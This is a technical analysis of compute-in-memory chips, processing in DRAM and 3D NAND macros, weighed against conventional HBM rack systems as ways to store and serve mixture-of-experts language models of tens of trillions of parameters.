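*A Microprocessor implemented in 65nm CMOS with Configurable and Bit-scalable Accelerator* (2018) describes how this works. The chip sends one bit of each input to a row of cells. Each cell multiplies that bit by its stored bit, and the product is 1 only if both are 1. A product of 1 charges the capacitor and a product of 0 leaves it empty. Switches then connect all the capacitors in a column, and the charge spreads evenly among them. If m of N equal capacitors were charged to a voltage V, and each has capacitance C, the column settles at

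(m × C × V) ÷ (N × C) = (m ÷ N) × V

An ADC measures this voltage, which gives m, the number of products equal to 1.

Larger numbers take several such counts. Every number is a sum of bits multiplied by powers of two, so the chip can take a count for each pairing of a weight bit position with an input bit position, multiply each count by its place value, and add the results. In binary, the weights 2 and 1 are 10 and 01, and the inputs 4 and 5 are 100 and 101. Two weight positions and three input positions make six pairings. Three of them give a count of 1, with place values of 8, 4 and 1, and the others give 0. The sum is 13, the same as before. The weight bits sit in separate columns, which work at the same time, while the input bits usually enter one after another.

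The accuracy comes from the capacitors, which manufacturers make from the metal wiring above the transistors. Naveen Verma, chief executive of the American start-up EnCharge AI, said in *CEO interview charge based in memory compute at Encharge AI* (eeNews Europe) that these capacitors "only depend on the geometry", which chipmakers control well. But a transistor's current varies with temperature, supply voltage and small manufacturing defects. In simulations for *A Reconfigurable Computing In-Memory Macro with Charge-sharing-based Weighted Accumulator* (2026), mismatched capacitors reduced the accuracy of a small image classifier by only 0.5%.

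Noise still limits the precision of analog circuits. Yoshioka and colleagues cite estimates that analog circuits use less energy than digital ones for calculations at about 3 to 8 bits. At 1 or 2 bits, digital circuits use less energy because they are so simple, and from about 10 bits, thermal noise makes analog circuits need too much energy. Halving the noise voltage on a capacitor, which gains one bit of precision, takes four times the capacitance and roughly four times the energy.

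SRAM takes up a lot of chip area. The cell described by Yoshioka and colleagues has eight transistors, two more than usual, although its capacitor fits above them. *CAP-RAM* (2021) saves area by letting eight ordinary cells share one capacitor, but only one of the eight can compute at a time. Le Gallo and colleagues judged in 2022 that charge-based chips of a reasonable size could not hold more than about 10 megabytes of weights. Larger networks had to keep their weights in a separate memory and load them in parts.

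EnCharge designed its chip around this limit. In *The 1000X Play for 2035?*, its chief technology officer, Gopalakrishnan, describes the company's arrays as "Optimized for compute (not for storage)" and as not weight-stationary, meaning that the chip loads one set of weights, computes with it, and then replaces it with another. Programmers can therefore treat the chip much like the matrix units in a GPU, and it can run models far larger than its arrays can hold.

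But the model is stored in ordinary memory. According to EnCharge AI, its EN100 product comes with up to 128 gigabytes of LPDDR, the DRAM used in phones and laptops, and reads it at up to 272 gigabytes per second. A dense model with 8 billion parameters at 4 bits each has 4 gigabytes of weights. Reading them all for each token takes about 15 milliseconds, so a single conversation cannot exceed about 68 tokens per second, however efficient the arrays are. Batching helps, as it does on a GPU, because each read of the weights serves several conversations. The arrays make the arithmetic more efficient, which matters most in prefill and other work that reuses each weight many times, but they do not remove the limit set by memory bandwidth.

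Gopalakrishnan's plans for the next decade are consistent with this. They include stacking memory closer to the processor to save energy, and possibly shifting from models that write one token at a time to diffusion models. Diffusion models refine many parts of an answer together, so they depend more on arithmetic than on memory.

### Digital arrays

A digital SRAM array multiplies bits in the same way but adds the products with logic gates. The gates form an adder tree, which sums the products in pairs, then sums those results in pairs, and so on. Adding 256 products takes 255 adders in eight levels. The result is exact and requires no ADC.

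Digital arrays also benefit more than analog ones from new manufacturing processes. Smaller transistors make adders smaller, but *WWW* notes that ADCs suffer from noise in the most advanced processes. Yoshioka and colleagues cite a macro on a 3-nanometre process that multiplies 12-bit integers exactly. Other digital designs handle 16-bit floating-point numbers, which few analog arrays attempt. Yoshioka and colleagues found that digital designs had taken the lead in complete processors because compiler writers prefer hardware that always gives the same answer.

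However, the adders are bulky. *PICO-RAM* (2024), which proposes an analog alternative, argues that adder trees and the logic beside each cell greatly reduce the amount of memory per unit of area. Some designers save space by giving up exactness. One chip in the review by Yoshioka and colleagues replaces many of its adders with simpler gates and needs about half as many transistors, but has a typical error of 6.7%.

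Others combine both methods, computing the high-order bits digitally, where errors matter most, and the low-order bits with capacitors. *A 28nm 1.80Mb/mm2 Digital/Analog Hybrid SRAM-CIM Macro Using 2D-Weighted Capacitor Array* (2025) describes a macro that does this with 8-bit numbers and stores 1.8 megabits per square millimetre, compared with 3.78 for the 3-nanometre digital macro. At the higher density, a chip of 800 square millimetres, close to the largest that chipmakers can print in one piece, would hold about 380 megabytes even if it contained nothing else. A model with 28 trillion parameters would need about 37,000 such chips.

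PROTEUS, a research chip from Purdue University and the manufacturer TSMC, stores a model's weights in RRAM, which is denser than SRAM, and moves them to digital SRAM arrays on the same chip for computation. Because the RRAM does no arithmetic, its cells don't need precise conductances. The chip holds 4 megabits of RRAM, enough for about a million 4-bit weights. Its designers (Zheng, Massah Bavani and colleagues, *PROTEUS*) criticise earlier digital designs for behaving "more like 'logic' than 'memory'", because those chips need large buffers to feed their arrays, which brings back the data movement they were meant to avoid. PROTEUS reduces that movement by keeping the two kinds of memory close together, but each weight still has to move from the RRAM to the SRAM.

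### Processing in DRAM

Processing in DRAM (PIM) adds arithmetic units to the memory that already holds large models. A DRAM chip consists of blocks called banks. To read from a bank, the chip first copies a whole row of cells into a buffer and then sends a small part of that row through its pins. Many banks could deliver data at once, but they share the same pins, so most of the chip's internal bandwidth normally goes unused. PIM places the arithmetic units beside the banks to use that bandwidth.

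Samsung's LPDDR5X-PIM is a recent example. ServeTheHome's *Samsung LPDDR5X-PIM at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that a package has 16 gigabytes of DRAM, with 16 arithmetic blocks in its banks. Together the blocks read 614 gigabytes per second, eight times the 76.8 that the pins can carry.

To start a multiplication, the host processor sends the input vector to registers beside all the banks. A special read command then makes each block fetch 32 bytes of weights (64 weights at 4 bits each) from its own bank. The block multiplies them by the inputs, adds up the products, and keeps the partial sum in another register. After working through the matrix, the host switches the memory back to its normal mode and reads out the results. Only inputs and results cross the pins. The commands fit the standard DRAM interface, so Samsung's chip can work with a conventional memory controller.

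SK hynix's Accelerator-in-Memory (AiM) uses a similar design with GDDR6, the DRAM used in graphics cards. Khan and colleagues describe a processing unit in each bank with 16 multipliers and an adder tree, plus 2 kilobytes of SRAM that lets groups of banks exchange data. The host can start a computation in 1, 4 or 16 banks at once. UPMEM, a French company, instead gave each bank a small general-purpose processor. This makes its chips more flexible, but the processors can share data only through the host.

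These chips use digital arithmetic, which avoids the analog errors. Their main limitation is that they can do little of it. Samsung's package performs 2.4 trillion operations per second with 4-bit weights. It reads 614 gigabytes per second, or about 1.2 trillion such weights, and each weight takes a multiplication and an addition, so the blocks can use each weight only once as it arrives. That is enough for a single conversation. With a batch of eight, an ordinary processor can read each weight once through the pins and use it eight times, while the PIM blocks take eight times as long as they do for one conversation. This cancels PIM's eightfold bandwidth advantage if the processor has enough arithmetic units. At large batch sizes, PIM is better suited to reading the KV cache, because conversations mostly cannot share it.

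Even for one conversation, speed increases by less than bandwidth does. In Samsung's own test with Llama 3.1 8B, the number of tokens per second tripled.

PIM also leaves some data movement, since each weight still travels from its cell to the row buffer and then to the arithmetic unit. Researchers have proposed computing in the DRAM cells themselves by connecting several rows at once so that their charges mix, but Samsung's and SK hynix's chips do not do this.

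### Storing a model or borrowing it

The energy and time needed for writing largely determine whether an array should store a model or only compute on it. Khan and colleagues list a write energy of 1 to 10 femtojoules (thousandths of a picojoule) per bit for SRAM and about 100 picojoules for PCM, at least 10,000 times more. Analog writing also takes longer because of the repeated attempts. The pulses and readings for 30 attempts on HERMES take at least 27 microseconds, long enough for the core to complete about 50 full matrix-vector multiplications in its more accurate mode.

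Non-volatile cells also wear out with repeated writes. Khan and colleagues' comparison table lists an endurance of roughly 100,000 to 100 million writes for PCM and RRAM, although their text puts RRAM above 10 billion. A chip with too few PCM arrays to hold all of a model's weights would have to keep reloading them. At 100 reloads a second, each array would reach 100,000 writes in 17 minutes and 100 million in 12 days. PCM and RRAM arrays therefore have to hold all, or nearly all, of the weights they compute with. They are also poorly suited to storing the KV cache, which changes with every token, so a language model would need SRAM or DRAM alongside them.

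SRAM has neither problem, but the weights still have to be fetched before they can be written into it. Fetching a 4-bit weight from HBM3E takes about 14 picojoules, at least 350 times the energy of writing it into SRAM, which is at most 40 femtojoules. Yoshioka and colleagues conclude that frequent reloading effectively cancels the benefit of computing in memory and may be the critical obstacle to using SRAM arrays for larger models.

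That leaves non-volatile arrays as the main hope for keeping a very large model in place and computing with the cells that store it. Existing chips do not yet show much advantage in density, although the cells are small and surveys often describe them as dense. HERMES stores 4.2 million weights on a chip of 144 square millimetres, which is about 47,000 weights per square millimetre if only the cores are counted. The hybrid SRAM macro would fit about 450,000 4-bit weights per square millimetre, on an older manufacturing process. The comparison somewhat favours SRAM because a HERMES core also contains circuits for later processing steps, but converters and paired cells clearly use up much of the space that small cells save. Le Gallo and colleagues hope to improve density by packing the cells more tightly or stacking several layers of them.

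Mixture-of-experts models make poor use of such arrays. Kimi K3's router picks 16 of 896 experts for each token, so arrays that held all of them would be more than 98% idle while processing a single token. Idle arrays need not waste much power, because non-volatile cells keep their weights when the chip switches them off, as NeuRRAM does with unused cores. But the owner still pays for the converters and other circuits around every array. This is less of a problem for PIM, because most of a DRAM chip is ordinary storage. By capacity alone, 875 of Samsung's 16-gigabyte packages would hold the weights of a 28-trillion-parameter model.

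| Design | Precision | Density | Cost of rewriting weights | Can a large model stay in place? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analog non-volatile arrays | About 3 to 4 bits per weight on HERMES | Small cells, but about 47,000 weights per mm² of HERMES core | High: repeated pulses, and the cells wear out | Yes in principle, but chips like HERMES hold only millions of weights |
| Charge-based SRAM arrays | Typically up to 8 bits, with small errors | 1.8 megabits per mm² in a 28 nm hybrid macro | Low, apart from fetching the weights | No: the arrays load weights from other memory |
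| Digital SRAM arrays | Exact for integers; some support floating point | 3.78 megabits per mm² in a 3 nm macro | Low, apart from fetching the weights | No: the arrays load weights from other memory |
| Processing in DRAM | Digital, in several number formats | 16 gigabytes in a Samsung package | Low: ordinary DRAM writes | Yes, across many packages, though weights still move within each chip |

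## The case that compute-in-memory will allow much larger models

A large mixture-of-experts model uses only a small share of its weights for each token. Kimi K3, for example, uses about 4%. Moonshot could in principle expand it to 28 trillion parameters by adding experts while keeping the number used per token the same. Each token would need about as much arithmetic as before, but Moonshot would have to store another 25 trillion weights.

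In a conventional system, idle weights take up HBM, some of the most expensive memory on the market. HBM costs at least three times as much per gigabyte as DDR5, the standard server memory, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Memory Wall*, and makes up about half or more of the manufacturing cost of Nvidia's H100 GPU. Buyers pay more for HBM because of its bandwidth, but a weight uses that bandwidth only when the processor reads it.

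Supporters of compute-in-memory argue that the hardware could make idle weights cheap to store. A weight that stays in its array does not have to be fetched, and a non-volatile cell needs no power to keep it. The remaining cost is making the cell and its share of the surrounding circuits. If manufacturers stack many layers of cells over one set of circuits, each cell's share shrinks, and the cost of an idle weight falls towards that of a bare memory cell. Total parameters could then grow as fast as memory density.

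This would lead to larger models only if the cost of storing and serving weights, rather than the cost of training or a shortage of data, now limits model size.

### Mythic's 20 trillion weights

Mythic, an American start-up that makes analog chips from flash memory, published an early version of the argument in a series of essays. In *The Future of AI* (2021), the company said future AI hardware would need capacity (the number of weights a device can hold) and instant accessibility (the ability to use any of those weights within milliseconds without loading them from somewhere else). Mythic imagined a chip that held 1 trillion weights and used less than a watt, and a home "hub" that held 20 trillion weights within the size and power budget of a tablet. It described this as a 100,000-fold improvement that would take many years.

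A month later, in *Twenty Trillion Synapses Part Two* (2021), Mythic explained why it thought SRAM could not reach that scale. SRAM was becoming denser only slowly, and its cells leak current even when not in use. A digital device with trillions of weights would fill a room and draw enormous power while idle. Stacking many layers of non-volatile memory on a logic chip would solve both problems.

Mythic also had a reason to compute in that memory instead of just reading from it. Reading trillions of exact digital values from resistive cells would be slow and use a lot of power, because a resistive cell only lets current through, while an SRAM cell actively drives its output wire. Analog arrays avoid those exact reads, and Mythic claimed that the arrays could also pack eight times more information into the same memory.

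Mythic's own M1076 holds around 80 million weights, according to EEJournal, so a hub with 20 trillion weights would need 250,000 M1076s.

### IBM and full weight-stationarity

IBM has made a similar case for longer than most companies. Slides from IBM Research (2021) list zero standby power among the advantages of analog chips, along with a quick start because the chips do not have to fetch their weights. According to the slides, such chips also suit small batches.

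In a fully weight-stationary system, every weight has its own place in an array, so the system never has to swap weights in and out. *Tile efficiency is not system efficiency*, the abstract of an IBM Research talk, acknowledges that full weight-stationarity is hardest to achieve for mixture-of-experts models because they have so many weights to place.

Flat arrays are unlikely to provide enough room for much larger models. In 2021, *4K-memristor analog-grade passive crossbar circuit* concluded that ordinary single-layer memory could hardly fit a mixture-of-experts model with 137 billion parameters on a chip. Kimi K3 is 20 times that size. In *Deep Neural Network Inference with Analog In-Memory Computing*, a talk about IBM's research, Le Gallo (2025) predicted that 3D non-volatile memory would be "a game-changer" because it could keep even very large networks in place.

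### One expert per layer

If all the layers of a 3D array share the same input drivers and ADCs, only one layer can compute at a time. This is a drawback for dense models, which use all their weights for every token and so must run the layers in turn. It matters less for mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few experts per token. Each expert can have its own layer, so most of the idle layers are ones the token does not use.

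Julian Büchel and other IBM researchers tested this idea in *Efficient Scaling of Large Language Models* (Nature Computational Science, 2025). They simulated dense and mixture-of-experts language models running on a hypothetical 3D analog system and found that the mixture-of-experts models suited it better. According to Le Gallo, the simulated system processed up to 20 times as much per unit of chip area as Nvidia's A100 GPU and was up to 1,000 times as energy-efficient.

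To check whether analog noise would ruin the output, the researchers also trained a mixture-of-experts model with artificial noise and tested it on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. At about the noise level of IBM's HERMES chip, the model's accuracy was at least 99% of the ordinary software version's.

These results support the idea that stacked arrays suit mixture-of-experts models, but the 20-fold and 1,000-fold figures are weaker evidence. They are best cases for hardware that nobody had built. The A100 also dates from 2020, and Nvidia had released two newer generations by the time the study came out.

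### The IBM and Micron macro

Part of that hardware now exists. *3D-NAND-CIM* (Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a macro that IBM built with the memory manufacturer Micron, using 3D NAND flash, the stacked memory in phones and solid-state drives. The team made the flash on one wafer and the logic, including the ADCs, on a separate 14-nanometre die. They then joined the two by hybrid bonding, which connects copper pads a few micrometres wide on the facing surfaces.

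The macro has four arrays, called tiles, and each tile has many layers, called tiers. In each tier, 1,024 input wires cross 512 output wires. A weight occupies the four cells where two input wires cross two output wires, which lets the chip handle positive and negative values of both weights and inputs. A tier therefore holds 512 × 256 weights, and 48 tiers in each of four tiles hold

4 × 48 × 512 × 256 ≈ 25.2 million weights

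Narayanan and colleagues write this as 24M because they use "M" to mean 1,024 × 1,024, not one million. Their headline density of 4.8M weights per square millimetre is therefore about 5.03 million.

The chip writes the weights by erasing a block of flash and then setting its cells one by one to any of 16 conductances, so each cell stores 4 bits. It computes by selecting a tier and sending 8-bit inputs along the input wires in several slices. The ADC on each output wire counts how many times the current fills a small capacitor. Charge left in a partly filled capacitor at the end of a slice would normally go uncounted, so the team added a circuit that keeps it for the next slice, which made the results noticeably more accurate.

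Measured against exact calculations, the macro's errors were between those of digital circuits with 3-bit and 4-bit weights. At a faster setting, with 360 nanoseconds per matrix-vector multiplication, precision fell to the 3-bit level. The error was fairly constant across all 48 tiers, which is encouraging because stacking adds useful capacity only if every tier works well. However, the test data may have helped accuracy, because 90% of the inputs and half the weights were zero, so fewer cells conducted at once than with denser data.

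They then stored WideResNet-16-8, an image classifier with 11 million weights, on the chip. The macro did the matrix multiplications, and ordinary software did the rest.

| Test | Software | 3D-NAND-CIM | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 96.39% | 95.96% | 0.43 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 79.80% | 76.57% | 3.23 points |

The loss was more than seven times as large on the harder test, so a small drop on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence of how the same hardware would perform on a task that needs finer distinctions.

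### How much silicon 10 trillion weights would need

Narayanan and colleagues tabulate the densities of their macro and earlier chips, which can be used to estimate how much silicon a large model would need. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres. At 5.03 million weights per square millimetre, 10 trillion weights need about 2 million square millimetres, or 28 wafers. The table below gives the same calculation for other kinds of memory and for the 28-trillion-parameter target.

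| Memory | Weights per mm² | Area for 10 trillion | Wafers for 10 trillion | Wafers for 28 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D NAND flash, IBM and Micron | 5.03 million | 2 m² | 28 | 79 |
| NOR flash, 2022 chip | 420,000 | 24 m² | 340 | 940 |
| SRAM, 16 nm digital macro | 140,000 | 71 m² | 1,010 | 2,820 |
| Phase-change memory, IBM chip in Nature | 68,000 | 148 m² | 2,090 | 5,860 |
| Phase-change memory, HERMES | 29,000 | 349 m² | 4,930 | 13,800 |

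These figures assume that manufacturers can use the whole wafer and that every chip works, so the real wafer counts would be higher. The 3D NAND figure counts pairs of wafers, because each area of flash needs an equal area of logic bonded to it, so a 10-trillion-parameter model would take 28 flash wafers and 28 logic wafers.

Even so, the macro is 12 times as dense as the NOR flash chip, which has the same capacity as Mythic's M1076, and about 75 times as dense as the better of the two phase-change chips. Twenty-eight pairs of wafers is a modest order for a big chip factory, while thousands of wafers for a single copy of a model would be very hard to justify.

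But the comparison favours the macro in two ways. First, it treats the two chips' areas differently. For 3D-NAND-CIM, the researchers count only the 5 square millimetres of circuits that the macro needs, not the larger test chip. Their density for HERMES matches a calculation based on the whole chip, including parts outside the arrays. Using the 40.7 square millimetres that the same table lists as HERMES's effective macro area raises its density to about 103,000 weights per square millimetre and reduces the number of wafers needed for 10 trillion weights to about 1,400.

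The other is the choice of SRAM. The macro in the table stores 8-bit weights, so using 4-bit weights would halve its wafer count to about 500. The 3-nanometre digital macro in the review by Yoshioka and colleagues, at 3.78 megabits per square millimetre, would reduce the count to about 150. The flash macro is only about five times as dense as this digital macro. Flash still has advantages, because it does not leak when idle and a 14-nanometre logic wafer is much cheaper to make than a 3-nanometre one.

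The macro compares less favourably with conventional memory. Two million square millimetres is about 2,500 chips of the largest size that manufacturers can print in one piece. Ten processors, each with eight of the largest HBM4 stacks, could hold the same 10 trillion weights at 4 bits. Each stack contains many DRAM dies, so the numbers of parts are not directly comparable, but the macro is clearly not yet a more compact way to store a model.

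Mythic's single chip with 1 trillion weights is also far off. At the macro's density, it would need about 200,000 square millimetres, the area of 250 of the largest chips.

### The size of the logic

The flash cells are not what makes the macro big. They occupy only about 0.25 square millimetres, while the logic needs 5. Because the logic sits on top of the flash, the macro's footprint is whichever area is larger:

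density = number of weights ÷ max(logic area, flash area)

An idle weight in this macro therefore takes up 20 times as much chip area as its own cells. The claim that this area will shrink towards that of a memory cell is still a prediction about future designs.

Narayanan and colleagues expect the logic to shrink a good deal, because they designed the prototype for flexibility. A later version could replace its large SRAM blocks with small buffers and its programmable controller with a simpler fixed one. They would also remove spare calibration circuits and operating modes from the ADCs and input drivers. They do not estimate how much area this would save. If the logic shrank to 0.25 square millimetres, the macro would hold about 100 million weights per square millimetre, and 10 trillion weights would fit on one and a half pairs of wafers. That density is an upper limit for 48 tiers. A real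 design would probably fall well short of it, because the macro would still need its 2,048 ADCs.

Taller stacks could also raise density. With 96 tiers instead of 48, the same logic could serve twice as many weights, and the model would need half as many wafers. But the tiers share time on the ADCs, so each extra tier leaves less for the others.

For example, one matrix in Llama 3 8B has 4,096 × 14,336 weights, which would divide into 448 pieces of 512 × 256. If each piece takes one tier of a different tile, the matrix spreads over 112 macros with a total area of 560 square millimetres, and all its pieces can compute at the same time. The other 47 tiers can hold 47 more matrices of that size, perhaps from other experts. This works well for one conversation, because most experts are idle anyway. In a large batch, different tokens need different experts, and experts that share macros have to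 run one at a time.

*Area-Efficient In-Memory Computing for Mixture-of-Experts via Multiplexing and Caching* (2026) makes a similar trade-off with flat arrays by having several experts share one set of peripheral circuits. Both designs use less hardware per expert, on the assumption that each expert will be used rarely. This suits a model that grows by adding rarely used experts, but a data centre that serves many users at once may need a second copy of the popular ones.

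### From an image classifier to a language model

The network on the IBM and Micron chip is about 2.5 million times smaller than a 28-trillion-parameter model. Supporters can reply that a larger model would use more macros rather than bigger ones, so each macro would do the same job. That is a fair answer about capacity, but the experiment did not include the links that would carry results between about 1.1 million macros.

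Noise is also an open question. In the comparison table, the flash macro has a typical error of 4.1% of the largest output, compared with 2.7% for HERMES. Büchel's simulated language model kept its accuracy with noise at about the HERMES level, so the densest hardware seems to be noisier than what the model was shown to tolerate. The error depends on the data in each test, so the two percentages are only roughly comparable.

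Existing language models do not run well on analog hardware without changes. Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025), in *Analog Foundation Models*, report that off-the-shelf models on this hardware cannot match their performance with ordinary 4-bit numbers. *A3D-MoE* (2025), which describes a 3D accelerator for mixture-of-experts models, likewise says that analog arrays reduce the need for bandwidth but compromise accuracy.

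Developers can adapt a model by training it further with artificial noise. Le Gallo reports that IBM's software can do this for Phi-3-Mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, on a billion tokens in under six hours with 96 older Nvidia GPUs. Adapting a small model therefore takes little compute, but nobody has shown how much extra training a model with trillions of parameters would need, or how much accuracy that training would recover.

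### Dense memory without compute-in-memory

Even if stacked flash allows larger models, compute-in-memory may not be the reason. The density comes from the flash, and other designs can use flash without doing analog arithmetic in it. *NVLLM* (2026) proposes a near-memory design that places digital logic beneath 3D NAND to run a model's feed-forward layers, where most of the weights are. Attention and the growing KV cache stay in DRAM.

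Such designs also have problems, because flash cells sometimes return wrong bits, wear out with repeated writing, and leave little room for logic beneath them. Mythic's argument about the overhead of exact reads applies here too. If that overhead proves too high, analog arrays would have an advantage. Otherwise, near-memory designs could provide the same capacity without analog noise.

*Dissecting and Re-architecting 3D NAND Flash PIM Arrays* (2025) redesigns flash arrays to compute while losing as little density as possible. It targets token generation for one conversation at a time, where limited arithmetic matters least.

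Another objection comes from d-Matrix, an American company whose chips compute in SRAM and which therefore has a commercial reason to defend that approach. Lynley, writing for the company in August 2026, concedes that SRAM "can't elegantly reach the massive pool sizes" available with HBM. He recommends stacking DRAM vertically instead, which he says would put more than ten times as much memory on a card. With a larger pool on each card, a model needs fewer cards and less data has to move between them.

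Lynley agrees with the broader claim that memory limits model size. He says models shrank after GPT-4 because the hardware was not ready for them, and are growing again because it now is. Erdil attributed the shrinking partly to demand for cheaper models. Lynley's account also helps d-Matrix sell the stacked memory it wants to offer. His admission about SRAM is more credible because it counts against the company's existing chips.

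Some researchers who want to see compute-in-memory used in language models propose a limited role for it. The description of *Breaking the Memory Wall for LLMs*, a session at the chip-design software conference ICCAD, notes a "prevailing belief" that these devices lack the capacity, precision and reliability for large models. The organisers dispute this, but they propose using compute-in-memory for selected tasks, such as retrieving documents and storing context, alongside digital accelerators. The model's weights could then stay in conventional memory, and its size would still depend on how much of that memory a developer could afford.

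## The case that conventional memory will get there first

Nvidia's GB200 rack links 72 GPUs tightly enough to serve one model as a single machine. The rack has about 14 terabytes of HBM, almost exactly what the weights of the 28-trillion-parameter target model need at 4 bits each. Serving users also takes memory for KV caches, so one rack would not be enough, but three would. If so, developers can already buy the memory for the next tenfold increase by adding racks, without waiting for a new kind of chip.

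### The largest model a rack can serve

Engineers call a group of processors linked this closely a scale-up system. Nvidia's H100 scale-up system was a server with 8 GPUs and 640 gigabytes of HBM. A GB200 rack has more than 20 times as much HBM, mostly because it links more GPUs. Each of its GPUs has only 2.4 times as much HBM as an H100.

Nesov (2026), in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimated the largest model that such systems can serve at a reasonable speed:

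largest model = number of systems × (HBM per system ÷ 2) × (8 ÷ bits per weight)

This estimate reserves half the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for KV caches and uses the rest for weights. At 4 bits, each weight takes half a byte, so a model needs one byte of HBM per parameter once the KV cache space is included. The 28-trillion-parameter target needs 28 terabytes.

The systems form a pipeline. The first holds the model's early layers, the second holds the next ones, and each token passes through every system in turn. A longer pipeline holds a larger model but takes longer to produce each token.

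Nesov sets the minimum speed at 80 tokens per second for each user. He assumes that multi-token prediction, in which the model drafts several tokens and checks them together, yields three tokens per pass, so each pass can take up to 37.5 milliseconds. Each pass has to read all the weights, because in a large batch nearly every expert has at least one token to process.

If T is the time a system takes to read its entire HBM, it needs T ÷ 2 to read the half that holds weights, and N systems need N × T ÷ 2. The caches add another T ÷ 2 in total, however long the pipeline is, because each system reads only the caches of the requests passing through it at that moment. Therefore:

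time per pass = (N + 1) × T ÷ 2

A GB200 rack takes 24 milliseconds to read all its HBM. Two racks need 36 milliseconds per pass and three need 48, so Nesov sets the limit at two. The same calculation gives the other limits in the table. The years in the table include time for data centres to install each system in large numbers.

| System | Year | HBM per system | Time to read it all | Systems in the pipeline | Largest model at 4 bits |
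|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server | 2023 | 0.64 TB | 20 ms | 2 | 1.3 trillion |
| H200 server | 2024 | 1.1 TB | 30 ms | 1 | 1.1 trillion |
| GB200 rack | 2025 | 14 TB | 24 ms | 2 | 27 trillion |
| GB300 rack | 2026 | 20 TB | 36 ms | 1 | 20 trillion |
| Rubin rack | 2027 | 20 TB | 13 ms | 4 | 83 trillion |
| Rubin Ultra rack | 2028 | 110 TB | 13 ms | 4 | 442 trillion |

The Rubin rack has no more memory than the GB300 rack, but it can serve a model four times as large because it reads that memory almost three times as fast. The GB300 has more memory than the GB200 but reads it no faster, so its limit on model size is lower.

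Two GB200 racks fall just short of the target, at 27.6 trillion parameters before rounding, and a third would leave room to spare. With 14 terabytes of weights and the remaining HBM full of caches, a pass would take about 40 milliseconds, or 75 tokens per second. Two Rubin racks would take about 18 milliseconds, or 170 tokens per second.

Real speeds would be lower, because these figures count only the time spent reading memory. Nesov expects about 60 tokens per second where his method gives 80. Storing weights at 8 bits would halve every limit in the table. But a developer that accepts slower output can use a longer pipeline. Some developers also spread a model's experts across many scale-up systems, as DeepSeek does with V3. Nesov doubts this would work well for the largest models, because each layer would have to wait for messages to cross a slower network.

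The limits fit the history of model sizes reasonably well. GPT-4, at an estimated 1.8 trillion parameters, was somewhat too large for two H100 servers. Nesov estimates that developers in 2024 had enough computing power to train models of about 4.2 trillion parameters, but that the servers of the time could handle only a quarter of that. He thinks memory held models back most in 2024, which is also when Erdil found that they had shrunk. The agreement is encouraging, but demand for cheaper models would also have made models smaller.

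### Nesov's projection to 2031

A model that fits in memory still has to be worth training, so Nesov estimates how much computing power an AI company will have for pretraining (the main stage of training) and what model size would make good use of it.

| Year | Pretraining operations | Active parameters | Total ÷ active | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 1.3 trillion | 8 | 10 trillion |
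| 2027 | 6 × 10²⁷ | 3.8 trillion | 8 | 30 trillion |
| 2028 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7.9 trillion | 30 | 240 trillion |
| 2031 | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 48 trillion | 30 | 1,400 trillion |

On this projection, a developer reaches the 28-trillion-parameter target in 2027, using racks that Nvidia already sells.

For his computing figures, Nesov assumes that a company devotes 300 megawatts of processors to the 2026 model and 3 gigawatts to the 2028 model, for three months each. He assumes the processors run at 40% of their peak speed and mostly use 8-bit arithmetic. He also assumes that developers have at most 200 trillion tokens of unique training data. When that runs short, he expects them to compensate partly with larger models, which makes the 2031 model about four times as large as it would be with unlimited data.

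The jump from 10 trillion to 240 trillion total parameters in two years is more plausible than it looks, because active parameters grow only sixfold. The rest comes from designing models with 30 total parameters for every active one, up from 8. That ratio is realistic, since Kimi K3's is already about 27. A developer could also keep the older ratio, but would end up with a much smaller total.

Nesov thinks developers will choose the larger total parameter count because most of the cost of serving a model comes from its active parameters and its KV cache, so a company may as well fill the memory it has. He expects the largest models to be at least about as big as he projects. But he also says that once a model is this sparse, adding more inactive parameters does not improve its quality very much. Such a small gain would give developers little reason to build a 240-trillion-parameter model,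 even on hardware that can hold it.

### Checking the racks

Published specifications support the figures for Rubin. *The Rubin Era*, a personal blog post about the platform, lists 288 gigabytes of HBM per GPU, read at 22 terabytes per second. Together, 72 GPUs hold 20.7 terabytes and can read all of it in 13 milliseconds. SemiAnalysis likewise found that capacity had stayed the same since the GB300.

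Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reported in November that these racks were running at Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle Cloud, and that the first production shipments had brought Nvidia nearly $20 billion in a quarter. MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Unveils AI Agent Servers and SpaceX Orbital Computing Platform at GTC*, a machine-written summary of the event, reports that Nvidia's Ian Buck put production at more than 1,000 racks a month. If that is right, a month's output would make 500 pairs, each with enough memory to serve a 28-trillion-parameter model.

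The figure for Rubin Ultra has held up less well. It depends on Kyber, a new rack design with 144 GPU packages, each containing four processor dies and 16 stacks of HBM. In July 2026 SemiAnalysis reported that Kyber would not ship until 2028, more than a year late, because the large circuit board that connects its parts was so hard to make. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026) recounts that Nvidia had also cancelled a stopgap that joined two current racks back to back and replaced the four-die package with a two-die one. Nvidia answered only "Our roadmap is intact", without saying whether it meant the original or a revised one.

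The Decoder's *Nvidia's Kyber NVL144 reportedly pushed back more than a year* adds that the optical links for joining many racks into one system will not arrive until Feynman, the generation after Rubin. Nvidia plans to sell more racks of the current design in the meantime. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Rubin, Rubin Ultra Platforms Facing Design Spec Issues* is more optimistic, noting that the previous generation also had late design changes and still reached volume production on time.

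If the reports are correct, Rubin Ultra will first appear in racks of 72 two-die packages. If each die keeps its four stacks of 48 gigabytes, such a rack would hold 27.6 terabytes, a quarter of the 110 in Nesov's table. Four such racks could serve about 110 trillion parameters instead of 442 trillion. His 240-trillion-parameter model would need nine racks and would run at just under 50 tokens per second by his method. The delay therefore makes the 2028 projection slower and more expensive to achieve on Nvidia hardware, but it does not affect the 28-trillion target, which needs only racks already in production.

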